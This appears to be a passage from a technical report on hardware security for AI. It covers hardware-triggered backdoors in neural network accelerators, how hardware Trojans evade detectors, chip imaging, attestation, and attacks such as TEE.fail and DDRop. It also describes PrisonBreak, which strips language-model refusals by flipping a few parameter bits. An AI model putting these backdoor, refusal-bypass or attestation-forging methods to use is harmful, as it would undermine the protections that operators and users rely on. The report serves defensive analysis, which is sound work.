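Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released firmware that blocks the most serious variants. In NC State's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data*, Samira Mirbagher Ajorpaz, one of the researchers, says that a real remedy requires new hardware and that interim defences add too much overhead for production use. The paper reports more moderate overheads. Keeping AMX permanently powered on uses up to 12 percent more power. Resetting it whenever the processor switches between programs slows work by less than 2 percent at under ten switches a second, but by 30 percent at a thousand.

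### Which checks catch which attack

GATEBLEED changes nothing, so no inspection of the chip or the model would reveal tampering. The three backdoors respond differently to the same checks.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Comparing the stored model with a clean copy | Running the same input on other hardware | Brief retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Evil from Within* | The chip's design, then a device in service | Finds nothing | Shows a different answer if the input contains the trigger | Replacements worked out afresh for the retrained model still succeed |
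| HAMLOCK | The chip's design and the model's weights | Finds the altered neurons | Shows a different answer if the input contains the trigger | Leaves the attack working |
| Hardware-triggered backdoor | The model only | Finds the altered parameters | Shows a different answer for the target image | Removes nearly all |

Comparing the stored model with a clean copy detects two of the three, but someone who downloads a model from a public site usually has no clean copy. A company that trained its own model has one, but would have to read the weights back from the finished device, which Amgain and colleagues consider practically impossible.

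Running the model elsewhere is the most general check. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the accelerator's answers with those of the same quantised model run in software, though they note that a mismatch would not identify the trigger. The check also works only if the tested inputs include a triggered one. A company that rechecked a random 1 percent of its live inputs would have about a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 100 attacks, but only a 1 percent chance of catching an attack that occurred once.

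Other proposals are less developed. Warnecke and colleagues suggest shuffling the order in which parameters reach the accelerator. The Trojan would then replace the wrong ones, which would disable it but not reveal it. Amgain and colleagues want chip-design tools to check the compiled model and the chip layout together, but have not built such a tool. Swarup Bhunia, a member of the group, proposes inspecting the finished silicon and monitoring the model's internal behaviour as it runs, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*.

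### What researchers have shown for language models

None of the three backdoor studies tested a language model. Bhunia told Help Net Security that he expects HAMLOCK's method of watching neurons to apply to language models, with a different payload, and that his group is working on such attacks.

In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) made language models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse by flipping 5 to 25 bits of their parameters. This worked 80 to 98 percent of the time across ten open-source models. A Trojan that can replace 30 parameters could make that many changes, so the number of changes is unlikely to be the obstacle, although nobody in these studies has combined the two attacks.

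The rounding differences behind Möller's attack also occur in language models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of the most likely next word fragment varied because of numerical effects alone. In runs on two and four GPUs, the variation averaged 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and less than 0.1 in FP16, which keeps more digits. These shifts can change a word in the output, often without making the final answer wrong. They also make tampering harder to detect, because an owner who sees two GPUs give different answers may attribute the difference to rounding.

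One remedy is to make every GPU add numbers in the same order. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tests routines that do this for language models on the A100, L40S and H100. If all the GPUs produced identical results, a hardware-triggered backdoor would have no differences to trigger it. Any difference that still appeared between chips would be a reason to investigate.

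GATEBLEED comes closest to an attack on a language model, but the mixture-of-experts model it targets was trained on only 784 English sentences. The paper also identifies code in widely used AI libraries, including Hugging Face and PyTorch, that could leak in the same way. It demonstrates working attacks for only some of these cases, and none on a large commercial model.

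## Checking a chip's design and its silicon

An engineer who suspects the chip itself can look for a Trojan in the design before manufacture or in the finished silicon. The design is easier to examine because it is still readable text, and correcting it costs far less than replacing chips. But changes made at the factory appear only in the silicon.

### Simulation and formal proof

Engineers simulate a design by running it as software, feeding it inputs and comparing the outputs with the specification. Simulation works on large designs, and chip companies already do a great deal of it. Behnam (2018), in *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust*, estimates that verification takes about 60 percent of design effort. Simulation can find a Trojan that breaks a normal function, but it rarely finds one that adds a hidden function.

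Coverage tools record which parts of the design the tests have exercised, but a Trojan can go undetected even when the tests run every line of the code, because a line can run many times without the values that trigger the Trojan. MERO chooses inputs that push rarely active wires to their rare values several times each, which makes a trigger's conditions more likely to coincide. But MERO does not account for the payload, so a Trojan could fire during the test without changing any output the tester sees. Later researchers searched for inputs that also carry the effect through to an output.

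Formal verification uses proof to cover every possible input. In equivalence checking, a tool feeds two designs the same inputs and joins each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 when they differ. A solver then searches for an input that makes any of these gates give 1. If it proves that none exists, the designs behave identically. This is strong evidence when checking a later version against a trusted original, but the buyer of a licensed block has no such original.

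Property checking needs only one design. The engineer writes a rule, for example that a status light must never depend on the encryption key, and the tool looks for a counterexample. Many tools search only a fixed number of clock cycles, so they cannot rule out a trigger that waits for a 56-bit counter to fill unless they can also prove that the rule carries over from each cycle to the next. Behnam also notes that turning security aims into exact rules takes expertise in both verification and security, and that engineers have no accepted criterion for deciding when they have tested enough.

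*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) lists information-flow tracking among the core methods. This technique follows a secret through the circuit. Engineers label each bit of a key as secret, and the tool passes the label to every gate output that the key can influence. If a key bit enters an AND gate whose other input is 0, the output is 0 whatever the key is, so the label stops there. If a label reaches a debugging pin, the design leaks information about the key.

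However, the encrypted output of an encryption circuit is supposed to depend on the key, so engineers have to exempt it. One of the Trojans that researchers added to OpenTitan replaced a block of output with the key, encrypted for the attacker, so the key would leave through the exempted output.

### Trojan detectors and the designs that evade them

Around 2010, researchers began to build tools that need neither a rule nor an original. These tools rely on a hidden circuit doing nothing during ordinary tests.

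Unused Circuit Identification (UCI), the first of the three methods Behnam compares, looks for pairs of signals that carry the same value throughout the tests. If two signals never differ, the logic between them has had no effect and may be a dormant payload. An attacker can evade UCI by arranging the logic so that no such pair exists, and Behnam cites published Trojans that UCI misses.

VeriTrust looks for inputs that seem unnecessary. Suppose an output depends on two data signals, except when two trigger signals are both 1, and the tests never set both to 1. If the tool ignores the untested combinations, the data signals alone determine the output, so the trigger signals look redundant and the tool flags them.

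FANCI estimates, without using test results, how often a change in each input would change a circuit's output, and flags inputs with very little influence. In a comparison with a fixed 64-bit value, one input bit affects the result only when the other 63 already match, which has a probability of 2^-63.

DeTrust, a method for designing Trojans, defeats both VeriTrust and FANCI by spreading the trigger over several clock cycles. If the designer splits the 64-bit comparison into groups of four bits, with flip-flops between the stages, each bit affects its group's result whenever the other three bits match, which is one time in eight. Many harmless circuits have inputs with less influence than that, so FANCI does not flag the Trojan. Ordinary tests also exercise every small group, so VeriTrust finds nothing redundant.

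FANCI's user could set a stricter threshold, but the tool would then flag many harmless gates. UCI and VeriTrust raise more false alarms when the engineer has run fewer tests. FANCI's result doesn't depend on the customer's tests, so an attacker can run it on a Trojan in advance and adjust the Trojan until FANCI passes it.

### AI assistants in 2026

Hasan and colleagues survey language models that help with each stage of a security review, from listing what needs protection to writing tests and formal rules. They then had a system of AI agents examine one module of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source AI accelerator design. The module forwards configuration requests to the rest of the accelerator.

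The agents planned and ran a simulation that sent the module 31 requests without any proof of privilege, and the module accepted all of them. It forwarded 30 to working parts of the accelerator, and the system flagged these as security violations. The other request went to an address that no part uses.

Each request contains an address, some data and two control bits, but no field for the sender's privileges, so the module could not refuse a request based on them. Hasan and colleagues limit their conclusion to this module because the surrounding chip may filter requests before they reach it. The agents did routine review work, but nobody had hidden anything for them to find.

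*VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat assistant of the same name that draws on a library of 28,221 articles and runs open-source design tools. The University of Florida team gave it an encryption circuit in which they had planted a Trojan with a three-byte trigger. The Trojan leaks a key through a status light, one bit at a time over eight cycles.

VeriChat worked in four steps:

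- A syntax check found no errors.
- A tool that converts the code into circuit elements showed seven flip-flops that the component shouldn't need.
- VeriChat wrote a simulation that entered the trigger sequence, and the light gave out the key.
- VeriChat wrote a formal rule that the light must stay off after the sequence, and the checker found a violation. This took three attempts, because the first two sets of rules also covered other signals and failed on those.

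This was an easy case because the extra flip-flops had names such as "trojan_armed" and "leak_bit_cnt", which no real attacker would use, and the assistant could read the trigger bytes in the code. The simulation is better evidence that the Trojan works than the formal result. The checker reported the violation at its first step, but the trigger takes three successive bytes, so the checker had probably started from an arbitrary internal state that the circuit might never reach.

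VeriChat's headline scores measure the accuracy of its answers. An expert judged 87.73 percent of its factual claims correct across 40 questions, and it rejected the premise of 23 of 25 questions built on invented facts. But Saha and colleagues do not report a detection rate over many designs or a count of false alarms on clean ones. VeriChat ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5, which OpenAI has since surpassed, so the experiment may understate what such assistants can now do.

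### Electrical tests and the golden reference

Factories test finished chips by applying input patterns and checking the results. Many chips have scan chains, which let the tester load and read the internal flip-flops directly. These cheap tests catch manufacturing defects and some Trojans that are always active, but they miss Trojans with rare triggers for the same reason that simulation does.

A dormant Trojan still draws a little power and slightly delays the wires it touches. Testers can therefore compare a chip's power use or timing with that of a golden reference, a chip known to be unaltered, but small differences between normal chips obscure the Trojan's effect. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), such measurements typically miss Trojans more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. In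 a processor with a billion gates, a Trojan of fewer than about 100,000 gates would go undetected, and the one that let King and colleagues log in to any account had 1,341.

The same paper describes adding a circuit to the chip to detect changes made during manufacture, and points out that a malicious factory can alter that circuit too.

Comparison also requires a golden chip, one known to be free of Trojans. The surest way to establish that a chip is golden is to dissect it, which destroys it. Testers can instead measure a batch, dissect a few and treat the others as golden if those are clean. *ZTEE*, an essay from the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, points out that testers who skip the dissection and only compare chips with one another will miss a Trojan that the factory has put in every chip.

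A chip can also be compared with its layout file, but few outsiders can get one. Flashbots says that foundries keep the building blocks for their processes confidential, and that their contracts stop designers from publishing layouts made with them. The essay lists a 130-nanometre process as the most advanced with open building blocks, while the leading processes are at around 2 nanometres. It suggests that a foundry could let a few chosen verifiers compare a chip with the secret layout and publish the resulting image as a reference for everyone else. The foundry would choose its own inspectors, though one honest inspector might be enough to expose a mismatch.

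### Comparing photographs with the layout

*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, describes how Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and others in Bochum tested how well this comparison works in 2023, on chips made by four processes from 90 to 28 nanometres. The team could not add Trojans to existing chips, so Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips, altered the layout files instead. The others then looked for mismatches without knowing what or where they were.

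The team removed material from the chips and took several thousand electron-microscope images of the lowest layers. Software compared each standard cell, a ready-made block such as a single logic gate, with the cell at that position in the layout. The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip.

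The researchers published their images, which Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to find out why the smallest chip was harder. Their own method compares the positions of vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots. These are the results of both methods for the changes that swapped one cell for another.

| Process | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found by via positions | False alarms with via positions |
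| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found every swap, though bright spots in the 65-nanometre images confused it badly. (Dorschel and colleagues say it reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but their figures show a reduction on only two.)

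Harder swaps than these were possible. To check whether cells looked alike because of poor images or because their layouts were similar, Dorschel and colleagues averaged up to 50 images of each type of cell and compared every pair of equal width with different functions. Five pairs on the 28-nanometre chip, and one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometres, had identical via patterns, so a sharper image of the same layer would not distinguish them by their vias. Most of these pairs had opposite functions, such as a gate that inverts its input and one that passes it on unchanged.

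The researchers expect even smaller processes to be worse. They may be right, but the trend depends on a single 28-nanometre library, because average similarity was almost the same on the three larger processes.

They then used such pairs to design, but not manufacture, a Trojan for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Two swapped cells at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, made the processor treat every program as privileged. This Trojan has no trigger, so a test that attempted a forbidden operation would expose it. A version with a trigger would need many more swaps.

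The designer can remove much of the danger by avoiding the ambiguous cells. At 28 nanometres, this meant excluding nine types, which increased the Ibex design's area by 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert an excluded cell, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Excluding these cells doesn't protect against altered doping, which this kind of imaging doesn't show.

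### X-ray imaging

X-rays can map a chip's wiring without grinding it away, though early high-resolution scans still required cutting out a small piece of the chip. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes cutting a pillar 10 micrometres wide from an Intel processor, because X-rays can penetrate only about 30 micrometres of chip. The team's later technique, ptychographic X-ray laminography, tilts the whole chip so that the beam crosses it at an angle, then rotates it. A computer reconstructs the wiring from the patterns of scattered X-rays. When the team planted a small flaw in the design file for a 16-nanometre chip, the mismatch with the scan was obvious.

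The scans are slow and cover small areas. Scanning a square 0.3 millimetres wide at a resolution of 500 nanometres took 30 hours, and scanning a region 40 micrometres wide at 19 nanometres took 60 hours. At these rates, a chip of one square centimetre would take nearly four years at the coarser resolution and more than 400 years at the finer one. Levi and Aeppli expect better X-ray sources and optics to make the beam up to 10,000 times stronger. If scanning sped up by the same factor, the finer scan would take about 16 days.

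Their apparatus can hold an area of at most 1.2 by 1.2 centimetres, while the processor dies in leading AI accelerators are several times larger. It also needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Laboratory machines are more convenient but resolve less detail. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports a laboratory instrument that can image features of 160 nanometres, but the finest wires in advanced processors are tens of nanometres apart. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a resolution of 4 nanometres with the institute's synchrotron.

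Higher resolution may still not expose every swapped cell. Dorschel and colleagues expect the lowest wiring layer to look nearly identical for pairs of cells whose contacts are in the same places. A map of the wiring could miss those swaps too.

### How many chips to inspect

Because inspection is slow and usually destructive, an inspector can examine only a sample. If someone has altered a share f of the chips in a large shipment and the inspector picks n chips from it at random, each has a 1 − f chance of being clean. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of catching at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

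This assumes that the inspector recognises every altered chip. If the inspector recognises an altered chip only with probability d, f × d replaces f in the formula. The table shows how many chips must be inspected for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one altered chip.

| Share of chips altered | Perfect inspection | Inspection that misses half, at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 percent | 1 | 5 |
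| 10 percent | 29 | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Reverse-engineering 299 chips would cost about $75 million at the old upper estimate of $250,000 per chip, and 2,995 chips would cost about $750 million. Matching cells against a layout should cost less than working out an unknown circuit, but a person still has to check each false alarm. If every chip produced 91 false alarms, as in the best 28-nanometre result, a sample of 299 would produce about 27,000.

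The right-hand column is also optimistic because it assumes that misses are random, so inspecting another chip might catch a Trojan missed in the first. The results from Bochum suggest that misses depend on the type of Trojan. If the attacker swapped two cells that look identical, the inspector will miss the swap in every chip. If an inspection method cannot detect half of the possible Trojans, its chance of success is at most 50 percent, however many chips are destroyed.

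A clean sample also doesn't prove that the rest of the shipment is clean. If 1 percent of the chips were altered, a sample of 299 would probably include at least one of them. But a shipment of 100,000 could pass this test and still contain several hundred altered chips. Sampling is less practical for small purchases. If a batch of 1,000 contains one altered chip, the inspector must destroy 950 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

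An attacker who knows where chips are going can avoid the inspected sample by altering only the chips meant for one customer. Flashbots suggests assigning chips to buyers at random after the inspection, so nobody at the factory can tell which buyer will get which chip. This would be hard to arrange for a customer who orders a custom part.

### When the Trojan is in the design file

All the imaging work assumes that the layout contains no Trojan. If a rogue engineer or the vendor of a licensed block has put one in the design, the foundry will manufacture it as drawn and the photographs will match the layout. Imaging therefore supports only the belief that the factory followed the design. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) separates this from a second belief that a buyer also needs, that the design itself is secure.

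To connect a chip's design to its silicon, engineers would have to examine the design code for Trojans, prove that the layout implements the code, and then match the layout to the silicon. Doing this for an AI chip is still a research problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which studies how states could check each other's use of AI, lists comparing a scanned layout with the design code among the unsolved challenges. For an FPGA, even a perfect match would leave the customer's gateware unchecked.

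### The chip that the customer installs

Grinding a chip down for the microscope destroys it, so the chips that go into service have never been inspected this way. Flashbots notes that a dishonest inspector could also use false images to accuse an innocent manufacturer, because nothing ties a set of images to a particular chip.

X-ray laminography is non-destructive in that it leaves the wiring intact. But Levi and Aeppli's team removed the packaging from its Intel processor, and HEXUS reports that the later technique requires polishing the chip down to 20 micrometres. A customer probably couldn't put such a chip back into a server.

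Flashbots prefers infrared light, which passes through silicon and can image a chip from behind while it stays on its board. The image is coarse and shows which areas have no transistors, but not how the transistors elsewhere connect. A 64-bit trigger needs more than 100 gates, which may be enough to notice, but a swap of two cells would go unnoticed. The method also needs a clear view of the back of the chip, which the tamper-resistant shield on AMD's planned Versal TR devices will cover.

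## Roots of trust and remote attestation

Remote attestation gives a customer evidence about an installed chip that they cannot look inside. The device signs a report identifying itself and the code it has loaded, and a computer elsewhere checks the report. The process starts from a root of trust, a small part of the chip that the customer has to trust because every later check depends on it.

### From a fixed key to a signed report

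The root of trust usually consists of a secret key and a short program. The manufacturer writes the key into the chip during production, often by blowing tiny fuses, and puts the program in read-only memory, which no update can change. At power-up the chip runs this program first, starting a process called secure boot. The program loads the next stage of firmware and checks the manufacturer's digital signature on it. If the signature is valid, that stage runs and checks the one after it.

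Old firmware with a serious flaw still has a valid signature after the maker releases a fix, so chips with rollback protection store a minimum version number and refuse anything older. *Part II*, the technical volume of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) proposal for AI chips that enforce agreed rules, describes a common physical attack on secure boot. The attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. A chip without protection against such glitches may then accept the forged code.

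Secure boot tells an outsider nothing, so the chip also records a measurement of each stage. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the code changes. The chip can combine the measurements in a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = H(old value, H(next stage))

Here H is the hash function. Malicious code that loads late in the sequence can add its own entry but cannot remove earlier ones.

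Suppose a hospital wants to process patient records on a GPU in someone else's data centre. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The hospital's computer picks a random 256-bit number and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU puts this number, its measurements and settings such as whether debugging is on into a report, and signs the report with its attestation key.
3. It returns the report with certificates in which the maker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine GPU.
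4. The hospital checks the certificates and the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the values the maker has published.

The hospital sends the records only if every check succeeds. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. An attacker who had recorded a billion reports would have about a 10^-68 chance of holding one with the right number.

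Remote attestation does not by itself prevent relaying, in which an attacker passes the challenge to a genuine machine elsewhere and returns that machine's answer. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with the encryption used for web connections. The team tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented a relay. In the attack, the client checked a legitimate server but then encrypted its data to a malicious one. The weakness affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

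### DICE and SPDM

If every stage of firmware used the same attestation key, a flaw in any stage could expose it. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a specification from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, gives each layer its own secret. At power-up, fixed logic combines the chip's permanent secret U with the hash of the first layer of firmware, then locks U away until the next reset. The first layer does the same for the second:

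K1 = F(U, H(layer 1))

K2 = F(K1, H(layer 2))

F is a one-way function, so nobody can compute K1 from K2 or U from K1. Each layer derives a signing key from its secret and certifies the key of the layer above. If an attacker alters layer 2, K2 changes, and the certificate for the new key shows the altered measurement. If the attacker breaks into a genuine layer 2 and steals K2, the maker can release a corrected version, which has a different hash and therefore a new secret. Verifiers can then reject the old version.

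SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), from the standards body DMTF, defines the messages a computer and a device exchange during attestation. The two first agree on a protocol version and a set of algorithms. The computer then fetches the device's certificates, sends a random challenge and requests signed measurements. They can then set up an encrypted session. Because the protocol is a shared standard, a server from one company can check a GPU or network card from another. SPDM does not specify which measurements are good, so the verifier still needs a list of expected values, normally from the device's maker.

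### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Most roots of trust are proprietary. Caliptra and OpenTitan are the best-known designs with published source code, and both are built around small RISC-V processors, which use an open instruction set.

| | Caliptra | OpenTitan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders | AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | Google and lowRISC, a British non-profit company |
| Form | A block inside a larger chip, such as a processor or GPU | Mainly a separate security chip, with a version for use inside larger chips |
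| Main work | Gives the larger chip an identity, measures its firmware and signs reports | Does similar work for a whole machine, and also stores keys and responds to tampering |
| Products | AMD plans to use it in future GPUs | Google chose Chromebooks as the first product |

There is little product news about accelerators. According to a survey presented in February 2026, AMD was still planning to use Caliptra in GPUs. Google announced in 2025 that the Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton had begun producing OpenTitan chips, but these are for laptops and don't help buyers of AI servers.

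Caliptra lets a chip's owner add a random secret of their own after delivery. The chip derives a second identity from both this secret and the factory secret, so someone who copied only the factory secret cannot compute the second identity's key.

Publishing the source code lets outsiders look for flaws and hidden functions. The buyer still needs evidence that the silicon matches that code. When OpenTitan runs on an FPGA, the bitstream must also match the code, and researchers have altered that bitstream.

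### Trusted execution environments on GPUs

Attestation matters most for trusted execution environments such as Intel's SGX. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine with keys that the cloud provider's software never holds.

Nvidia extends the protected area to its GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the GPU starts in a confidential state, and that the hardware encrypts both its link to the processor and the NVLink connections between GPUs. The GPU releases its session keys only after its attestation succeeds. According to Intel's documentation, checking such a system requires both Intel's service, which checks the processor's evidence, and Nvidia's, which checks the GPU's.

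*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) identifies the earlier H100's unencrypted high-bandwidth memory and NVLink traffic as its main security weaknesses, which the next generation fixed. In their survey *SoK*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) see only a minimal physical threat to memory stacked inside the accelerator's package. They seem right about cheap attacks, since an attacker would have to open the package, whereas the host's main memory plugs into sockets that anyone with access to the server can reach.

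Attestation can also miss a component. Arm's Mali GPUs, used mainly in phones and other small devices, contain a control processor with its own firmware. According to *FAARM* (2025), designs for secure computing on these GPUs trusted that firmware without checking it, and an attack called MOLE exploited this by loading a malicious version. Such firmware could copy protected data or quietly change an AI model's answers. The paper proposes that the device's most privileged software verify the firmware's signature before any protected task starts.

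### A comparison of 51 designs

Wang and colleagues compared 51 academic and industrial designs for trusted execution environments on accelerators. These designs used 44 accelerator devices, 34 of which had no attestation. Only Huawei, Graphcore and Nvidia had deployed a complete attestation mechanism, each on specific products. Without a root of trust in the accelerator, an attacker can substitute an emulated device or an unauthorised component, or load a malicious bitstream onto an FPGA.

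The figure of 34 reflects the devices researchers had available and is misleading as a measure of market share. The list includes an Nvidia GTX 460 SE, a consumer card from around 2010, and several devices that existed only as simulations. Both AMD entries are also consumer cards. The better-supported finding is that designers often leave out protection, as 30 of the 51 designs lack memory encryption that their setting requires.

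Some research designs for FPGAs build attestation into the programmable logic or derive a key from physical differences between chips. A verifier then has to check the bitstream as well as the firmware. This check is only as reliable as the FPGA's bitstream protection, which has failed in several FPGA families.

### Approving single jobs with WADJET

Attestation verifies the code a device loaded, but genuine code can still give an accelerator the wrong instructions. Wang and colleagues point out that most schemes protect individual commands, so a malicious host could insert or reorder steps in an AI task.

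*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) addresses a narrow part of this problem on FPGAs that contain a processor. To start a matrix multiplication, software writes 12 values into the accelerator's registers, including the addresses of the inputs and output and the sizes of the matrices. The accelerator runs with whatever values are there. WADJET puts a gate, built in the FPGA's logic, on the only path to those registers. A separate board approves each job by encrypting all 12 values together with a sequence number. The gate checks the whole job, confirms that the sequence number is higher than any it has already accepted, records the number, and only then writes the values.

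In a software model, El-Hadedy mixed the first part of one approved job with the rest of another. When the model checked each value separately, 8,000 of 11,000 mixtures started a job that nobody had approved. Checking the whole job stopped them all. In a test on a Zynq-7020 chip running a small language model, the gate let all 21,000 approved jobs through and blocked 14,700 that had been altered or sent again. A formal proof also verified its release logic for every possible input, though the proof treats the cipher as a black box and applies to the source code, not the finished circuit. The gate takes up 7.45 percent of the chip's lookup tables and adds about ten microseconds to each job, roughly 1 percent of the accelerator's running time.

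The prototype doesn't protect control of the FPGA itself. On this family, software on the processor can reset the logic or load a different configuration, so a fully compromised processor could load a design without the gate. El-Hadedy states that the surrounding platform must prevent this. The gate also doesn't protect the data at the approved addresses, so an attacker could change a model's weights without altering a job.

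### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the protected environments of Intel and AMD servers, which the team disclosed in October 2025. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. They place an interposer, a small circuit board for watching signals, between the processor and a DDR5 memory module. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the team built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

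The attack works because the memory encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Signing software often processes its secret number a few bits at a time, using those bits to pick an entry from a table. By matching encrypted texts, the researchers could tell which entry the software had picked and recover the secret from that. One signing operation was enough to extract the Intel key that certifies a machine's attestations. Intel's service rated the machine as fully up to date.

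With that key, the team could sign a report claiming that any code was running inside a TDX machine when it was running with no protection. They passed Nvidia's check without breaking its GPU, by presenting a genuine attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own. This worked because only the processor's evidence tied the GPU's attestation to a particular machine, and they could now forge the processor's evidence. They ran a language-model service and a notebook tool this way, outside any protected environment. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

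Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirmed that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that an update cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) traces the weakness to a commercial choice by chip makers, who gave up the stronger memory protection of Intel's first version of SGX in server processors to reduce the performance overhead. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

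### Later attacks, with and without physical access

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a cheaper attack. Its interposer system costs $159 in parts when built in batches of ten and can be installed in minutes. It runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 devices slowed the memory and were easier to notice. After one brief visit to install it, the attacker does everything else in software.

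The DDRop device drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data, which still decrypts correctly. On Intel's TDX, this let the researchers start a virtual machine with any backdoor they chose and overwrite the record of what it had loaded. Intel's own firmware then signed the false record. The attack doesn't leak a key that Intel could revoke. It also works in TDX's stronger integrity mode, which Intel had recommended as extra protection against Battering RAM, an earlier interposer attack. The effect on AMD's processors is more limited. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies again placed the attack outside their threat models.

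That position is consistent, but it leaves out people customers may want protection from. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre insiders, technicians who tamper with servers in transit, and governments that compel access to the hardware. Intel advises customers to find out how well the machines they trust are physically protected, and notes that owners can identify their own machines by certificate. Some services now accept only listed processors or ask for evidence that a machine is in a known data centre. Governments have also taken up location checks of this kind.

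Other attacks do not require physical access to the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a malicious cloud company could use the server's start-up firmware to prevent AMD's protection from initialising properly, while the processor still reported that initialisation had succeeded. The company could then read protected memory and forge attestation reports. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed the flaw in April 2026 after warning AMD, which issued firmware updates.

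### Post-quantum signatures and permanent keys

Nearly all of these schemes use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one and sign firmware that chips already in use would accept. The danger is greatest for parts with long lives, such as FPGAs and the controllers that manage servers.

Lattice Semiconductor's Sentry software protects server firmware from an FPGA on the motherboard. Help Net Security's *Lattice Sentry 5.0 brings quantum-resistant firmware security to AI data centers* reports that version 5.0 adds three signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. ML-DSA is a general-purpose method. LMS and XMSS rely only on well-understood hash functions, but each signature uses up a one-time key, and reusing a key can let someone forge signatures. LMS and XMSS suit firmware because makers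 sign it rarely. At one release a week, a set of 1,024 one-time keys would last nearly 20 years. Sentry also supports DICE, SPDM and the revocation of old keys. The article repeats the company's description and gives no outside test results.

Unlike a fixed chip, an FPGA used as a root of trust can receive new checking logic as gateware. But the circuit that checks the gateware is permanent. AMD's UltraScale FPGAs check RSA signatures in silicon, and no update can add another method. If RSA were broken, owners would have to rely on the chips' built-in AES protection, which quantum computers threaten far less.

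Permanent keys are a risk even without quantum computers. Chips usually store a hash of the maker's public key in fuses, and some have room for a few replacements. Once those are used up, an owner whose supplier loses control of its signing key has to replace the hardware. A chip's own secret normally cannot be replaced. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, in which the researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor and read out the seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD can correct the firmware flaw, but it cannot change a seed fixed in fuses. Someone who already has the seed can forge reports that the processor runs the corrected firmware. A verifier cannot tell from a report whether anyone has copied that processor's seed, so a cautious one might reject every processor of that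 generation.

### The maker at the root of the chain

Attestation, when nobody has broken it, shows that a device with a key endorsed by the maker runs code that the maker signed. It does not show that the maker is honest or that the chip is free of malicious changes. For example, the two swapped cells that gave every program full privileges on the Ibex processor would not change the firmware. A chip altered in that way would pass every check in the hospital's exchange, and its report would describe the code accurately.

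Attestation schemes build on this assumption. *PAL*M* (2026), a method for proving facts about how someone trained or ran an AI model, assumes that Nvidia's H100 hardware is trustworthy. Bellemare lists six assumptions behind current trusted execution environments, including that the design is sound, that the factory followed it, and that nobody, including the maker, kept a copy of the root key.

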